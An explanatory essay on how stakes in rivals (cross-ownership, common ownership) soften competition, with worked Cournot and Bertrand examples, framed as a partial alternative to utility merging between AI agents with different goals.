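# Stakes in rivals: cross-shareholding and common ownership as partial utility merging between AI agents

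## What is a stake in a rival, and what does it have to do with merging goals?

A stake in a rival is an enforceable claim to a fixed fraction of what a competing firm or agent earns or owns. Companies and investors have held such stakes for centuries. Economists study them because an owner who profits when a rival does well has less reason to compete hard against that rival. Some people who think about advanced AI have worked on how two AI systems with different goals could cooperate without endless bargaining and policing. One proposal is that the systems merge their goals into a single goal. Swapping stakes looks like a milder version of merging, since each system would gain when the other gains.

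### Owning part of a competitor

*Cross-Ownership* (Snyder, 2024), a teaching note on high-tech industries, explains the basic worry using the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. When Lyft wins passengers from Uber, people who own only Lyft shares are better off, while people who own shares in both companies gain on one holding and lose on the other. If Lyft's managers act for all of their shareholders, including those who also own Uber shares, they have less reason to compete for Uber's passengers.

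The logic is even simpler when one company owns part of its rival. Suppose Lyft held 20% of Uber and each passenger brought $5 in profit to whichever company carried her (these numbers are invented). Without the stake, Lyft would gain $5 by winning a passenger from Uber. With it, Lyft would also lose its 20% share of the $5 Uber would have earned, so its net gain would be $4. A discount that cost Lyft $4.50 for each passenger it attracted from Uber would therefore be profitable without the stake but lose money with it. The stake discourages the discount even if the companies never communicate and Lyft has no goodwill toward Uber.

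The sum depends on each company's operating profit, which is what it earns from its own business before any income from stakes. In the example, Lyft's total income is its operating profit plus 20% of Uber's. Economists distinguish operating profit from total income because two firms can own stakes in each other. Lyft's income would then include a share of Uber's income, which would already include a share of Lyft's.

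Lyft's imagined holding is a passive stake, which gives its holder income but no say in the other party's decisions. Real shareholdings often combine income with control, and Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, analyse them separately as financial interest and corporate control. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 11*, part of the US merger guidelines of 2023, covers both. A holder with votes or a board seat may push the target firm to compete less aggressively, and a holder with access to confidential plans may use them to coordinate with the target or to pre-empt it. But the Department also expects the holder itself to compete less hard, even where it cannot influence the target. In its example, a firm may decide against developing a new product feature because the customers it would win would come from a company it partly owns.

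In cross-ownership, also called cross-shareholding, rivals hold stakes in one another. In common ownership, the same outside investors hold stakes in several rivals, like the people with shares in both Uber and Lyft. Snyder calls both cross-ownership, while the Department of Justice separates them and also counts a one-way holding in a competitor as cross-ownership.

Under cross-ownership, the firm that sets the price or output itself receives part of the rival's profit. Under common ownership, it receives nothing from the rival, and competition softens only if managers act on their shareholders' wider portfolios, which is much more open to dispute. Two AI agents that swapped claims on each other's resources would be cross-owners, so their case doesn't require that assumption.

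### Competition without stakes

To say that a stake softens competition, we need to know what competition looks like without it. Economists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. The parties can still do badly in a Nash equilibrium.

In Cournot competition, rivals choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. Say two firms make the same product at a cost of 10 per unit, and the price is 100 minus their total output. If each makes 30 units, the price is 40 and each earns (40 − 10) × 30 = 900. When its rival makes 30 units, a firm that makes *q* units earns *q* × (60 − *q*), which is highest at *q* = 30, so 30 units each is the Nash equilibrium.

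Both firms would earn more than they do in equilibrium if each made only 22.5 units. The price would rise from 40 to 55, which is worse for customers, and each firm would earn 1,012.50. But 22.5 units each is not an equilibrium. If one firm expected its rival to stay at 22.5, it would do best to make 33.75, which would raise its own profit to about 1,139 and cut the rival's to about 759.

In Bertrand competition, rivals choose prices and customers go to the cheapest or best-suited seller. If the two products are identical, either firm can take every customer by slightly undercutting any rival price above 10, so both end up charging 10, which is their cost, and earning nothing. If the products differ, perhaps because one shop is closer to some of the customers, each firm can charge somewhat more without losing all its customers, and prices settle above cost.

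Two rival firms with separate goals earn less in total than one firm owning both businesses would. The same thing can happen to any agents that want different things. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), by Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI, lists suboptimal Nash equilibria among the coordination costs caused by differences in values, along with monitoring costs and missed trades. By then, Dai had spent over a decade working on a more radical way to get rid of such costs.

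### Merging two goals into one

In a mailing-list message titled *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) noted that two corporations that want to cooperate can either trade or merge into one company, and that both options have overheads. Dai suggested that two AIs face the same choice, and that merging might suit them much better than it suits companies, chiefly because they would need to check the new system only once, while building it.

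Merging has a specific meaning here. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. The two AIs build a third AI whose utility function is a weighted average of theirs, and they transfer all of their information and physical assets to it. If *U*ₐ and *U*ᵦ are the original utility functions and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1, the new AI maximises

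*U* = *w* × *U*ₐ + (1 − *w*) × *U*ᵦ

Suppose that AI A wants as much forest as possible and AI B wants as many telescopes as possible. Their successor plants trees and builds telescopes, putting each piece of land and each tonne of metal where it adds most to the weighted total. A and B have to bargain over the weight *w* before they merge, because afterwards only the successor remains.

Dai also described a version without a third AI, in which A and B each modify themselves to maximise the same combined function. Dai thought this should work just as well if someone, such as a trusted third party, could verify and enforce the agreement. But Dai noted that once all minds have combined into two large groups, no third party remains to supervise the last merger. In *utility merging*, which covers both versions, two agents replace their separate goals with one weighted sum of both, called their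 *joint utility*. Either a single successor or both original agents then pursue it.

A single weighted sum is somewhat idealised, even when both AIs are willing to merge. They may disagree about facts as well as goals, so Dai's definition averages their beliefs along with their utilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two players with different beliefs and different utility functions who build one machine to act for both. It derives a condition that the machine's policy must satisfy to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Under that condition, the priority the machine gives each player can shift over time, so a weight fixed at the start is not enough. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes situations in which two AIs that are rational by the standards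 of decision theory would refuse to merge into a rational AI but would agree to merge into an irrational one.

Developers train today's AI systems without writing out a utility function for them, so there may be no explicit functions to average. Two such systems could still negotiate over what a jointly built successor should value, but that would be less exact than adding two functions together.

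### Goals that contain the word "my"

Forests and telescopes are easy cases because B, or a successor, can pursue a goal like "more forest" without knowing that A wanted it. Goals such as "my survival" and "my resources" are harder because their meaning depends on who holds them.

Suppose that A and B both have the goal "I should hold as many resources as I can". The words are the same, but A's goal is about A and B's is about B. In *de dicto and de se reference matters for alignment*, an essay on how goals refer to things, the "me" in such a thought refers to the thinker, the one whose means of action the thinker controls. It doesn't work like a name that somebody else could look up. (Philosophers call this *de se* reference.) So if A and B copy their goals word for word into a successor C, both halves of the weighted sum are now about C. C will want its own survival and resources, and neither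 A nor B had any reason to build an agent that wants those.

The obvious repair is to replace the pronouns with names, so that C maximises a weighted sum of A's resources and B's resources. This function is well defined, but it is no longer the goal A had, and it needs a rule for who counts as A once someone has copied A, retrained it or switched it off. Dai's recipe also has A hand over everything it owns, which is about the worst thing A could do if its goal is "my resources", unless C holds the assets on A's behalf. In that case A has a claim on C's holdings, which already looks much like a stake.

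Self-interested agents may still be able to merge. An agent might accept the rewritten goal if it expected to end up with more under the new arrangement, but it would have to change what it cares about, and the change can be very large. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes an example from Carl Shulman, who was writing about groups of copied minds. In the example, a first strike would destroy an enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. That would be a disaster for inhabitants who care about themselves, but no worse than routine deletion and replacement for a superorganism, whose members share one set of values and do not mind which copies survive.

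Rewriting goals can also conflict with features that somebody deliberately built into an AI. Dai argues in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) that an AI designed to let a human shut it down or change how it works seemingly could not merge with an AI that lacks this provision, because their successor would have to either keep the provision or drop it.

### Changing what an agent earns

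Swapping stakes requires less than merging goals. Suppose that A and B give each other an enforceable claim to 30% of their earnings and keep the remaining 70%. Each still wants more resources for itself. Nobody has edited a goal or built a successor, and the only identities that matter are those of the payer and the payee. But A's income is now 70% of what A earns plus 30% of what B earns, so taking a customer from B costs A something, as it did Lyft in the invented example.

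An agent's retained share (*s*) is the fraction of its own earnings that it keeps in such a swap, here 0.7. Its profit weight (λ) is the value it places on one unit of the other agent's operating profit relative to one unit of its own, here 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. A profit weight of 0 is pure rivalry, and a weight of 1 is full internalisation, where a unit of profit counts the same whoever earns it.

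Changing an agent's income can lead to the same action as changing its goal. But if the stakes lapsed, A would go back to treating B as a plain rival, whereas an agent that had merged its goal with B's would still care how B did, because B's results would be part of what it wanted.

While the stakes last, though, the resemblance to merged goals can be close. If A and B each keep half of their earnings and give the rest to the other, both receive half of the combined total. Anything that raises the total then raises both incomes, so both agents rank the options in the same order as a single agent that weighted the two sets of earnings equally. In the Cournot market above, such an agent would produce 45 units and earn 2,025, while the two rivals without stakes produce 60 units and earn 1,800 in total. With smaller stakes, the agents' rankings may differ from the single agent's.

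Suppose two agents keep their own goals, but each receives a fixed fraction of the other's earnings. Would their choices in Nash equilibrium be the same as those of a single agent maximising a weighted sum of both goals? If not, how much would the choices differ?

The analysis assumes that A can enforce its stake in B, so that B cannot hide its earnings from A, refuse to pay, or move its business into a new entity on which A has no claim. Company law, accounting rules and courts make this roughly true for firms. AI agents have no settled equivalent, although merging goals would also require enforcement and verification.

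## How does a stake turn into a weight on the rival's profit?

In the 30% swap between A and B, the profit weight λ was 0.3 ÷ 0.7, the share an agent receives of the other's earnings divided by the share it keeps of its own. Only this ratio affects its choices, because halving both shares would halve its income from every option and leave the same option best. The two shares are harder to calculate when rivals own stakes in each other, because each firm's income then depends on the other's.

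### Two firms that own shares in each other

Suppose that firm 1 and firm 2 each own 25% of the other as a passive stake. Let *π*₁ and *π*₂ be their operating profits and *V*₁ and *V*₂ their total incomes. Then

*V*₁ = *π*₁ + 0.25 × *V*₂

*V*₂ = *π*₂ + 0.25 × *V*₁

Substituting for *V*₂ gives *V*₁ = *π*₁ + 0.25 × *π*₂ + 0.0625 × *V*₁, and solving for *V*₁ gives

*V*₁ = 1.067 × *π*₁ + 0.267 × *π*₂

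Firm 1's weight on firm 2's profit is therefore 0.267 ÷ 1.067 = 0.25, the same as its stake in firm 2. With only two firms, the weight always equals the stake, whatever stake firm 2 holds in firm 1. If firm 1 owned 30% of firm 2 and firm 2 owned 10% of firm 1, firm 1's weight would be 0.30 and firm 2's would be 0.10.

Firm 1 receives more than a dollar for each dollar it earns because it owns part of firm 2, which owns part of firm 1. If firm 1 earns an extra $100 of operating profit, firm 2's income rises by $25, because firm 2 owns a quarter of firm 1. Firm 1 owns a quarter of firm 2, so $6.25 comes back. Firm 2 then has a claim on a quarter of that, and so on in ever smaller amounts. In total, firm 1's income rises by $106.67 and firm 2's by $26.67. Their accounts show $133.33 of new income, although the firms earned only $100.

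*Indirect Shareholding Within Japan's Business Groups* (Flath, 1991) describes this effect as double counting in the stock-market value of Japanese companies that own shares in one another. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) corrects for it by separating a firm's book value, which includes its holdings in other firms, from its market value, which is the book value times the fraction that outside investors own. *Optimal Regulation and Investment Incentives in Financial Networks* (2025) credits the argument for this correction to Brioschi, Buzzacchi and Colombo (1989) and Fedenia, Hodder and Triantis (1994).

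In the example, outside investors own 75% of each firm. They receive 80 through firm 1 (75% of 106.67) and 20 through firm 2 (75% of 26.67). The total is 100, which is what the firms earned. The double counting doesn't affect the weight either, since firm 1's outside shareholders always receive 75% of *V*₁ and so want *V*₁ to be as large as possible.

### Longer chains of ownership

With many firms, it's easier to write all the equations at once:

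*V* = *π* + *A* × *V*, and therefore *V* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ × *π*

Here *V* and *π* are lists with one entry per firm. *A* is a table of stakes whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the fraction of firm *j* that firm *i* owns. *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1, and the exponent −1 stands for the matrix version of division. The solution exists as long as outside investors own some part of every firm.

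Dietzenbacher, Smid and Volkerink, in *Horizontal Integration in the Dutch Financial Sector*, use this method for firms with passive stakes in each other. They took the mathematics from input-output analysis, which traces how the products of one industry feed into others. The inverse equals an endless sum:

(*I* − *A*)⁻¹ = *I* + *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …

*I* stands for each firm's own operating profit and *A* for the stakes it holds directly. *A*² covers stakes held through one other firm, *A*³ covers stakes held through two, and so on. Firm *i*'s weight on firm *j*'s profit is the entry for *i* and *j* in the sum of these matrices, divided by *i*'s diagonal entry.

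In a chain of stakes, the later terms can shrink quickly. Suppose firm 1 owns 20% of firm 2, firm 2 owns 20% of firm 3, and there are no other stakes. Firm 2's income is *π*₂ + 0.2 × *π*₃, so firm 1's income is *π*₁ + 0.2 × *π*₂ + 0.04 × *π*₃. Firm 1 has a weight of 0.04 on firm 3's profit even though it owns no shares in firm 3.

Indirect stakes matter more when they form loops. If three firms each own 20% of both of the others, each firm's weight on each rival is 0.25 rather than 0.20, because the two rivals' holdings in one another give it an additional indirect stake in both.

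In real ownership data, indirect stakes have usually been modest. In 1995 the insurer AEGON owned 12.85% of the bank ABN AMRO and 6.25% of ING, which owned 16.57% of ABN AMRO. Dietzenbacher and colleagues calculate that the route through ING and some smaller loops raised AEGON's total interest in ABN AMRO to 13.93%.

Flath examined Japan's six main keiretsu, groups of companies that own shares in one another. For each pair of firms, Flath calculated the direct stake that would by itself lead to the same choices as all the group's holdings combined. Any excess over the actual direct stake counted as indirect shareholding. In 1980 the average direct stake of one group member in another was 0.74%, and the average indirect stake was 0.17%. Flath considered this large enough to help explain why the groups existed. But together the stakes come to less than 1%, a tiny weight on any one company's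 profit.

### Shareholdings and swaps

In the example with mutual 25% shareholdings, firm 1's outside investors end up with 80% of firm 1's operating profit and 20% of firm 2's. Two agents can create the same incentives without shares through a one-off swap in which each gives the other 20% of its own earnings.

If both agents have the same retained share *s*, then each receives *s* of its own earnings and 1 − *s* of the other's, so

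λ = (1 − *s*) ÷ *s*, and *s* = 1 ÷ (1 + λ)

For example:

| Retained share *s* | Profit weight λ, and the equivalent mutual shareholding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 |

A swap reaches λ = 1 only at *s* = 1/2, when each agent gives away half of what it earns. Mutual shareholdings can only approach λ = 1, because reaching it would require each firm to own 100% of the other, leaving no outside owners. If *s* falls below 1/2 in a swap, λ rises above 1 and each agent gains more from the other's earnings than from its own. At *s* = 0.4, for instance, λ is 1.5.

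The weight from a mutual 25% claim depends on how the contract defines the 25%. If each agent hands over 25% of everything it receives, including its income from the other agent, the weight is 0.25, as with shares. If each hands over 25% of only what it earns itself, the weight is 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.33.

Swaps also differ from shareholdings in that the share an agent gives away affects its weight on the other's earnings. Suppose agent A gives B 40% of its earnings and B gives A 20%. A keeps 60% of its own earnings, so its weight on B's is 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or 0.33. B keeps 80% of its own, so its weight on A's is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. If A gave away less, its weight on B's earnings would fall because it would keep more of its own. Selling shares in firm 1 to firm 2 doesn't change firm 1's weight on firm 2's profit, because the new shareholder takes the same fraction of all of firm 1's income, wherever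 it came from.

### Owners who also own the rival

In common ownership, any weight on the rival's profit has to come from the firm's shareholders, and they may disagree. *Common-Ownership vs. Cross-Ownership* (Huse, Ribeiro and Verboven, 2023) gives the example of a firm with four shareholders who own 25% each, one of whom also owns 20% of a rival. That shareholder wants the firm to take the rival's profit into account and the other three don't, so it is unclear what weight the manager should use.

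The usual answer comes from Salop and O'Brien, who assume that shareholders care only about their financial returns and that managers maximise a weighted sum of those returns, weighting each shareholder by its share of control over the firm. Huse and colleagues say that this combines features of Rotemberg (1984), which analysed managers whose shareholders also own competitors, and Bresnahan and Salop (1986), which studied joint ventures.

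If each of the four shareholders has 25% of the control and 25% of the income, three of them receive 0.25 × *π*₁, and the fourth receives 0.25 × *π*₁ + 0.2 × *π*₂. Multiplying each return by the shareholder's control share of 0.25 and adding the results gives 0.25 × *π*₁ + 0.05 × *π*₂, so the firm's weight on its rival's profit is 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 0.2.

For any set of owners, firm 1's weight on firm 2 is

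λ₁₂ = Σ (control of firm 1 × share of firm 2's income) ÷ Σ (control of firm 1 × share of firm 1's income)

where Σ means adding up over all of firm 1's owners. If some firms also own shares in each other, the income shares have to include what each investor owns indirectly. Huse and colleagues point out that a person who holds only firm 1's shares becomes a common owner as soon as firm 1 buys part of firm 2.

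The formula can give weights of 1 or more even when many owners have no stake in the rival. *Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access* (2026), a study of the lithium supply chain, includes an example in which two partners each own half of a refiner and one of them also owns all of a competitor. The refiner's weight on the competitor's profit is 1, while the competitor's weight on the refiner's profit is 0.5. The partner with stakes in both gains a dollar from each dollar the competitor earns, but each partner gains only 50 cents from each dollar the refiner earns.

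A weight can also exceed 1. If a fund owns 10% of firm 1 and 20% of firm 2, and all other holdings are tiny, firm 1's weight on firm 2 is close to 2. The fund wants firm 1 to give up a dollar of profit whenever that brings firm 2 more than 50 cents.

Economists can put these weights into any model of competition. In *Characteristics Design* (Miyashita, 2026), for instance, firms choose the design and quantity of their products, and firms with common owners take rivals' profits into account in both decisions.

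### A concentration index that includes stakes

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is a standard measure of how concentrated a market is. It adds up the squares of the firms' market shares in percent, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and two equal firms score 50² + 50² = 5,000. Bresnahan and Salop adapted the index to joint ventures, and Salop and O'Brien applied the modified version (MHHI) to partial ownership more generally. With market shares *m*₁ and *m*₂, it is

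MHHI = *m*₁² + *m*₂² + *m*₁ × *m*₂ × (λ₁₂ + λ₂₁)

The extra term comes from Cournot competition. When firm 1 sells one more unit, the price falls for both firms. Without a stake in firm 2, firm 1 counts only the loss on its own units, so the gap between its price and its cost depends on its own market share. If it puts weight λ₁₂ on firm 2's profit, it also counts λ₁₂ times the loss on firm 2's units, so the gap depends on *m*₁ + λ₁₂ × *m*₂. Averaging this sum and firm 2's equivalent, weighted by market share, gives the index.

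Dividing the index by 10,000 and then by the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%) gives the average markup as a fraction of the price. The market where the price is 100 minus total output provides a check. Without stakes, the two firms sell 60 units in total at a price of 40, so the elasticity is 40 ÷ 60, or two thirds. The index divided by 10,000 is 0.5, and 0.5 ÷ (2/3) is 0.75. The firms' actual markup is 30 on a price of 40, which is also 0.75.

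With two equal firms and weights of 0.25 in both directions, the MHHI is 6,250. When both weights are 1, it reaches 10,000, the same as for a monopoly. The formula treats market shares as given, but changing the weights usually changes the shares, unless the firms stay identical.

### Income and control are different rights

All of these weights depend on who controls the firm, which is harder to observe than who owns it. Brito, Ribeiro and Vasconcelos (2017), in *Quantifying the Coordinated Effects of Partial Horizontal Acquisitions*, define a financial right as a right to receive part of the profits, and a control right as a right to influence the firm's decisions. Ordinary voting shares carry both rights, while preferred shares without votes carry only the financial right. A financial right changes its holder's incentives, while a control right changes the behaviour of the firm it applies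 to.

If firm 1 holds a passive 25% stake in firm 2, it puts a weight of 0.25 on firm 2's profit, while firm 2 still ignores firm 1's profit. If firm 1 also has complete control of firm 2, it runs firm 2 to maximise *π*₁ + 0.25 × *π*₂, so firm 2 acts as if a dollar of firm 1's profit were worth four times as much as a dollar of its own. A full owner would weight the two profits equally, so control with a small income share distorts firm 2's behaviour more than full ownership would.

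Votes can also make a difference when two firms hold shares in each other. Suppose each firm owns 25% of the other, and a different outside investor owns the remaining 75% of each. If the firms never vote their shares, each firm's weight on the other's profit is 0.25. Now suppose they do vote, and influence is always proportional to votes. Once indirect influence through the cross-holdings is counted, the investor in firm 1 has 80% of the control of firm 1 and the investor in firm 2 has 20%. Salop and O'Brien's formula then gives a weight of (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), or about 0.47.

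But an investor with 75% of the shares could outvote everyone else, which would bring the weight back down to 0.25. Influence often isn't proportional to votes. Huse and colleagues note that a shareholder with 49% of the votes may have no control if somebody else has 51%, while a shareholder with 10% may have full control if all the others are tiny. *Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (2009) makes the more general point that ownership is an objective quantity but researchers can only estimate control. Small holders can also form voting blocs, which don't show up in a list of shareholders.

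### How much the control assumption matters

Proportional control, the most common assumption in this literature, gives each owner a share of control equal to its share of the firm. Suppose a fund owns 10% of each of two firms with equal market shares, and nobody else owns shares in both. The weight then depends heavily on who owns the other 90% of each firm.

| Owners of the other 90% of each firm | λ under proportional control | λ if the largest owner decides alone | MHHI under proportional control |
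|---|---|---|---|
| Countless tiny holders | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 900 holders with 0.1% each | 0.92 | 1 | 9,587 |
| 90 holders with 1% each | 0.53 | 1 | 7,632 |
| A founder with 50%, the rest tiny holders | 0.04 | 0 | 5,192 |
| One holder with 90% | 0.01 | 0 | 5,061 |

The fund's stake is 10% in every row. Under proportional control, each owner's stake in the deciding firm counts twice, as control and as income, so a holder with 0.1% adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one millionth, to the bottom of Salop and O'Brien's fraction. All 900 such holders together add 0.0009, while the fund alone adds 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The weight on the rival's profit is then 0.01 ÷ 0.0109, or about 0.92, even though the holders of the other 90% want the firm to compete as hard as it can. The founder's 50% stake adds 0.25 to the bottom of the fraction, and the weight drops to 0.01 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.04.

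Huse and colleagues report that critics find such weights counter-intuitive when the owners without shares in the rival are highly dispersed. An alternative would be to average the owners' preferred weights in proportion to their shares. The fund would prefer 1 and everyone else 0, so the average would be 0.1 in every row of the table. That may be a fairer summary of what the owners want, but it's not obviously a better description of how much influence each has. Thousands of small shareholders who never coordinate may well have less influence than a single fund with 10%. If they formed a bloc, as in the last row, they would have almost all the influence.

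Supporters of the formula have tried to derive it from how shareholders elect managers. In the models that Huse and colleagues describe, an incumbent and a challenger each propose a strategy for the firm. Shareholders vote based on the returns they expect from each strategy and on a personal like or dislike of the challenger, which is unrelated to profit and which the candidates can't observe. To win, both candidates choose strategies that weight each shareholder's interests by that shareholder's influence over the result. If a fund that votes also owns part of a rival, the chosen strategy therefore competes less aggressively with that rival. Huse and colleagues also cite evidence from Aggarwal and co-authors (2019) that shareholder votes affect what managers pursue.

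An election model explains why top managers might care about shareholders' other holdings, but Huse and colleagues point out that middle managers often set prices and output and may not know what else the firm's shareholders own. They suggest reading the weight as how far common ownership could lead a firm to take its rivals' profits into account if its managers fully adopted their shareholders' interests. I think this is the right reading of the formula for common owners, and *Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access* is similarly cautious and calls proportional control an approximation.

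The weight also depends on which shareholders are counted. Some studies count only large institutional investors, which leaves out founders and other insiders, whose inclusion tends to lower the weight. Huse and colleagues report that most profit weights for S&P 500 companies fell by between 5% and 25% when Amel-Zadeh and co-authors (2022) added insiders and other holders of large blocks of shares.

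## How much less hard do rivals compete when they hold stakes?

How much stakes soften competition depends on how the rivals compete. If two firms choose quantities and each puts a weight of 0.25 on the other's profit, they gain about half of the extra profit a full merger would bring. With the same weights, they gain nothing if they choose prices and sell identical products at the same cost. Both results assume the firms compete only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later.

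### Choosing quantities

Reynolds and Snapp (1986) analysed stakes in rivals under Cournot competition in *The competitive effects of partial equity interests and joint ventures*. They concluded that partial ownership can reduce output and raise prices even when the stakes are fairly small, according to Rodriguez's summary in *Some Antitrust Concerns of Partial Equity Acquisitions* (1991), a staff paper from the US Federal Trade Commission.

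In the same two-firm market as before, where the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 10, each firm makes 30 units when neither holds a stake in the other. If firm 1 then sold one more unit, firm 2 would lose 30. With a weight of 0.25 on firm 2's profit, firm 1 counts 7.5 of that loss as its own, so it does better by making less.

With *N* equal firms, each putting weight λ on every rival's profit, a firm expands until the margin on one more unit equals the losses it counts:

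90 − *Q* = *q* + λ × (*Q* − *q*)

Here *q* is the firm's own output and *Q* is total output. Since the firms are equal, *Q* is *N* × *q*, and

*q* = 90 ÷ (*N* + 1 + (*N* − 1) × λ)

For two firms this gives:

| Profit weight λ | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Share of the gain from a full merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 29.0 | 41.9 | 927 | 24% |
| 0.25 | 27.7 | 44.6 | 959 | 52% |
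| 0.43 | 26.25 | 47.5 | 984 | 75% |
| 0.67 | 24.5 | 50.9 | 1,004 | 93% |
| 1 | 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.50 | 100% |

Small weights produce much of the extra profit. At λ = 0.25 the price has risen less than a third of the way from 40 to 55, but the firms already have about half of the extra profit. Their combined profit falls short of its maximum by the square of the distance between total output and 45. Without stakes that distance is 15 and the shortfall is 225. At λ = 0.25 the distance is about 10.4 and the shortfall is about 108. Increases in λ add very little profit near λ = 1. Two agents deciding how much of their earnings to swap would get three quarters of the gain by each keeping 70%, and the last quarter by going all the way to an even split.

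Customers lose more than the firms gain. When λ rises from 0 to 0.25, customers' surplus (the most they would pay minus what they do pay) falls by about 266, while the two firms together earn about 117 more.

With more firms there is more profit to recover, but recovering it takes more cross-holding. Five firms without stakes charge 25. If each put a weight of 0.25 on every rival, the price would be 35.7. López and Vives (2016), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, give the weight as α ÷ (1 − (*n* − 2) × α) when each of *n* firms owns a fraction α of every other. A weight of 0.25 among five firms therefore requires each to own a seventh of every other firm, so rivals would hold 57% of each firm. If they held only a quarter, as in the two-firm case, the weight would be about 0.08 and the price 28.7.

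All of this assumes the weights are mutual. *Cross-participated firms and welfare* (Fanti, 2011) shows that when only one of two firms holds a stake in the other, it cuts its output and its rival expands to fill part of the gap.

When a firm holds a stake in a rival, a small overlap between their businesses limits how many customers the stake can harm, but it doesn't lower the weight the firm gives the rival's profit in the market where they compete. Rodriguez objects that competitors often overlap in only a small part of their business, as Kuwait and British Petroleum did in the late 1980s, when the Kuwait Investment Office held 21.6% of BP. Kuwait's state oil company competed with BP mainly in refining and distribution, and the BP division that did this work earned 30.8% of BP's profit. Rodriguez calculates that Kuwait could lose at most 21.6% of the division's profit through its stake,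 about $152 million, and considers this too little to discourage competition. But a firm decides how hard to compete by comparing what one more sale brings in with what it costs. If the two Kuwaiti bodies acted as one, as Rodriguez assumes, each dollar of refining profit taken from BP would cost Kuwait 21.6 cents, however much BP earned elsewhere.

### Choosing prices for identical products

Suppose that the two firms sell identical products at a cost of 10, both charge some price above 10, and split the customers. Let Π be the total profit at that price. If a firm stays put, it gets Π ÷ 2 from its own sales and values its rival's half at λ × Π ÷ 2. If it cuts its price by a cent, it gets practically all of Π. So undercutting pays whenever

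Π > (1 + λ) × Π ÷ 2, which means whenever λ < 1

Both firms therefore end up charging 10 and earning nothing, just as they do without stakes. Even at λ = 0.9 and a price of 55, keeping that price is worth about 1,924 to a firm, while undercutting is worth almost 2,025. Adding more firms doesn't change this, since a firm that shares the market with *N* − 1 rivals gives up even more by not taking all of it.

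In the Cournot market, a firm that expands by one unit takes only a little from its rival, and a modest weight on the rival's profit is enough to make that unit unattractive. Here the smallest price cut takes the rival's entire business. The firm gains half the market's profit and counts λ times that amount as a loss, so it gains overall unless λ is 1.

At λ = 1 the firm is indifferent between sharing the market and taking all of it, so every common price from 10 to 55 is a Nash equilibrium, including 10, where no firm makes a profit. Bayona, López and Manganelli (2021), in *Common Ownership, Corporate Control and Price Competition*, also find equilibria with positive profits, up to the monopoly outcome, under common ownership. These exist when a manager gives her own firm's profit the same weight as the average profit of the other firms. With two firms, that condition is λ = 1.

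If two agents in such a market each gave the other 40% of their earnings, competition would still eliminate all their profit. If each gave 50%, λ would reach 1 and the monopoly price would become possible, though they would still have to coordinate on it.

### When one rival has lower costs

This result also holds for stakes of unequal size, as long as both firms have the same cost. Shelegia and Spiegel (2012) find in *Bertrand competition when firms hold passive ownership stakes in one another* that it changes when costs differ and the less efficient firm holds a stake in the more efficient one.

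Suppose firm 1 has a unit cost of 10, firm 2 has a unit cost of 40, and customers buy from the more efficient firm when prices are equal. Without stakes, firm 1 charges 40, serves everyone and earns 30 on each of 60 units, or 1,800. It can't charge more, because firm 2 would undercut it.

Now let firm 2 own 25% of firm 1. At a price of 50, firm 1 sells 50 units and earns 2,000, of which firm 2 receives 500. If firm 2 undercut, it would sell those 50 units itself at a margin of 10, and would also earn 500. So firm 2 has nothing to gain from undercutting at any price up to 50. In general the ceiling is

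(*c*₂ − α × *c*₁) ÷ (1 − α)

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two costs and α is firm 2's stake in firm 1. With a stake of one third, the ceiling in the example reaches 55, which is the price firm 1 would charge as a monopolist. A stake in the other direction would have no effect, because firm 2 sells nothing and has no profit for firm 1 to protect.

The formula gives only a ceiling. When firm 2 owns a quarter of firm 1, any price between 40 and 50 is an equilibrium, so the stake allows a higher price but doesn't guarantee one. A third firm with a cost of 45 and no stake in firm 1 would lower the ceiling to 45, because it would undercut any higher price.

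### When the products differ

Most firms that set prices sell products that are similar but not identical, and their customers don't all leave over a cent. Stakes then raise prices gradually again. Vives (2020), in *Common ownership, market power, and innovation*, gives the markup for *n* equal firms as

(price − cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ (own elasticity − λ × (*n* − 1) × cross elasticity)

A firm's own elasticity is the percentage of its sales that it loses when it raises its price by 1%. The cross elasticity is the percentage by which each rival's sales then rise. A stake in its rivals makes the firm value some of the customers it drives away, so it behaves as if fewer were leaving.

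To compare this with the earlier cases, let each firm's price be 100 minus its own output minus *d* times its rival's output, with unit cost 10 as before. At *d* = 1 the products are identical, and at *d* = 0 the firms don't compete at all. Working through the firms' choices gives

price = 10 + 90 × (1 − *d*) ÷ (2 − *d* − λ × *d*)

| How the two firms compete | Price at λ = 0 | Price at λ = 0.25 | Price at λ = 1 | Share of the gain from a full merger at λ = 0.25 |
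|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities, identical products | 40 | 44.6 | 55 | 52% |
| Prices, *d* = 0.5 | 40 | 42.7 | 55 | 33% |
| Prices, *d* = 0.9 | 18.2 | 20.3 | 55 | 11% |
| Prices, identical products | 10 | 10 | 10 to 55 | 0% |

The more easily customers switch between rivals, the less a given stake reduces competition, and the more profit the firms forgo by not merging fully.

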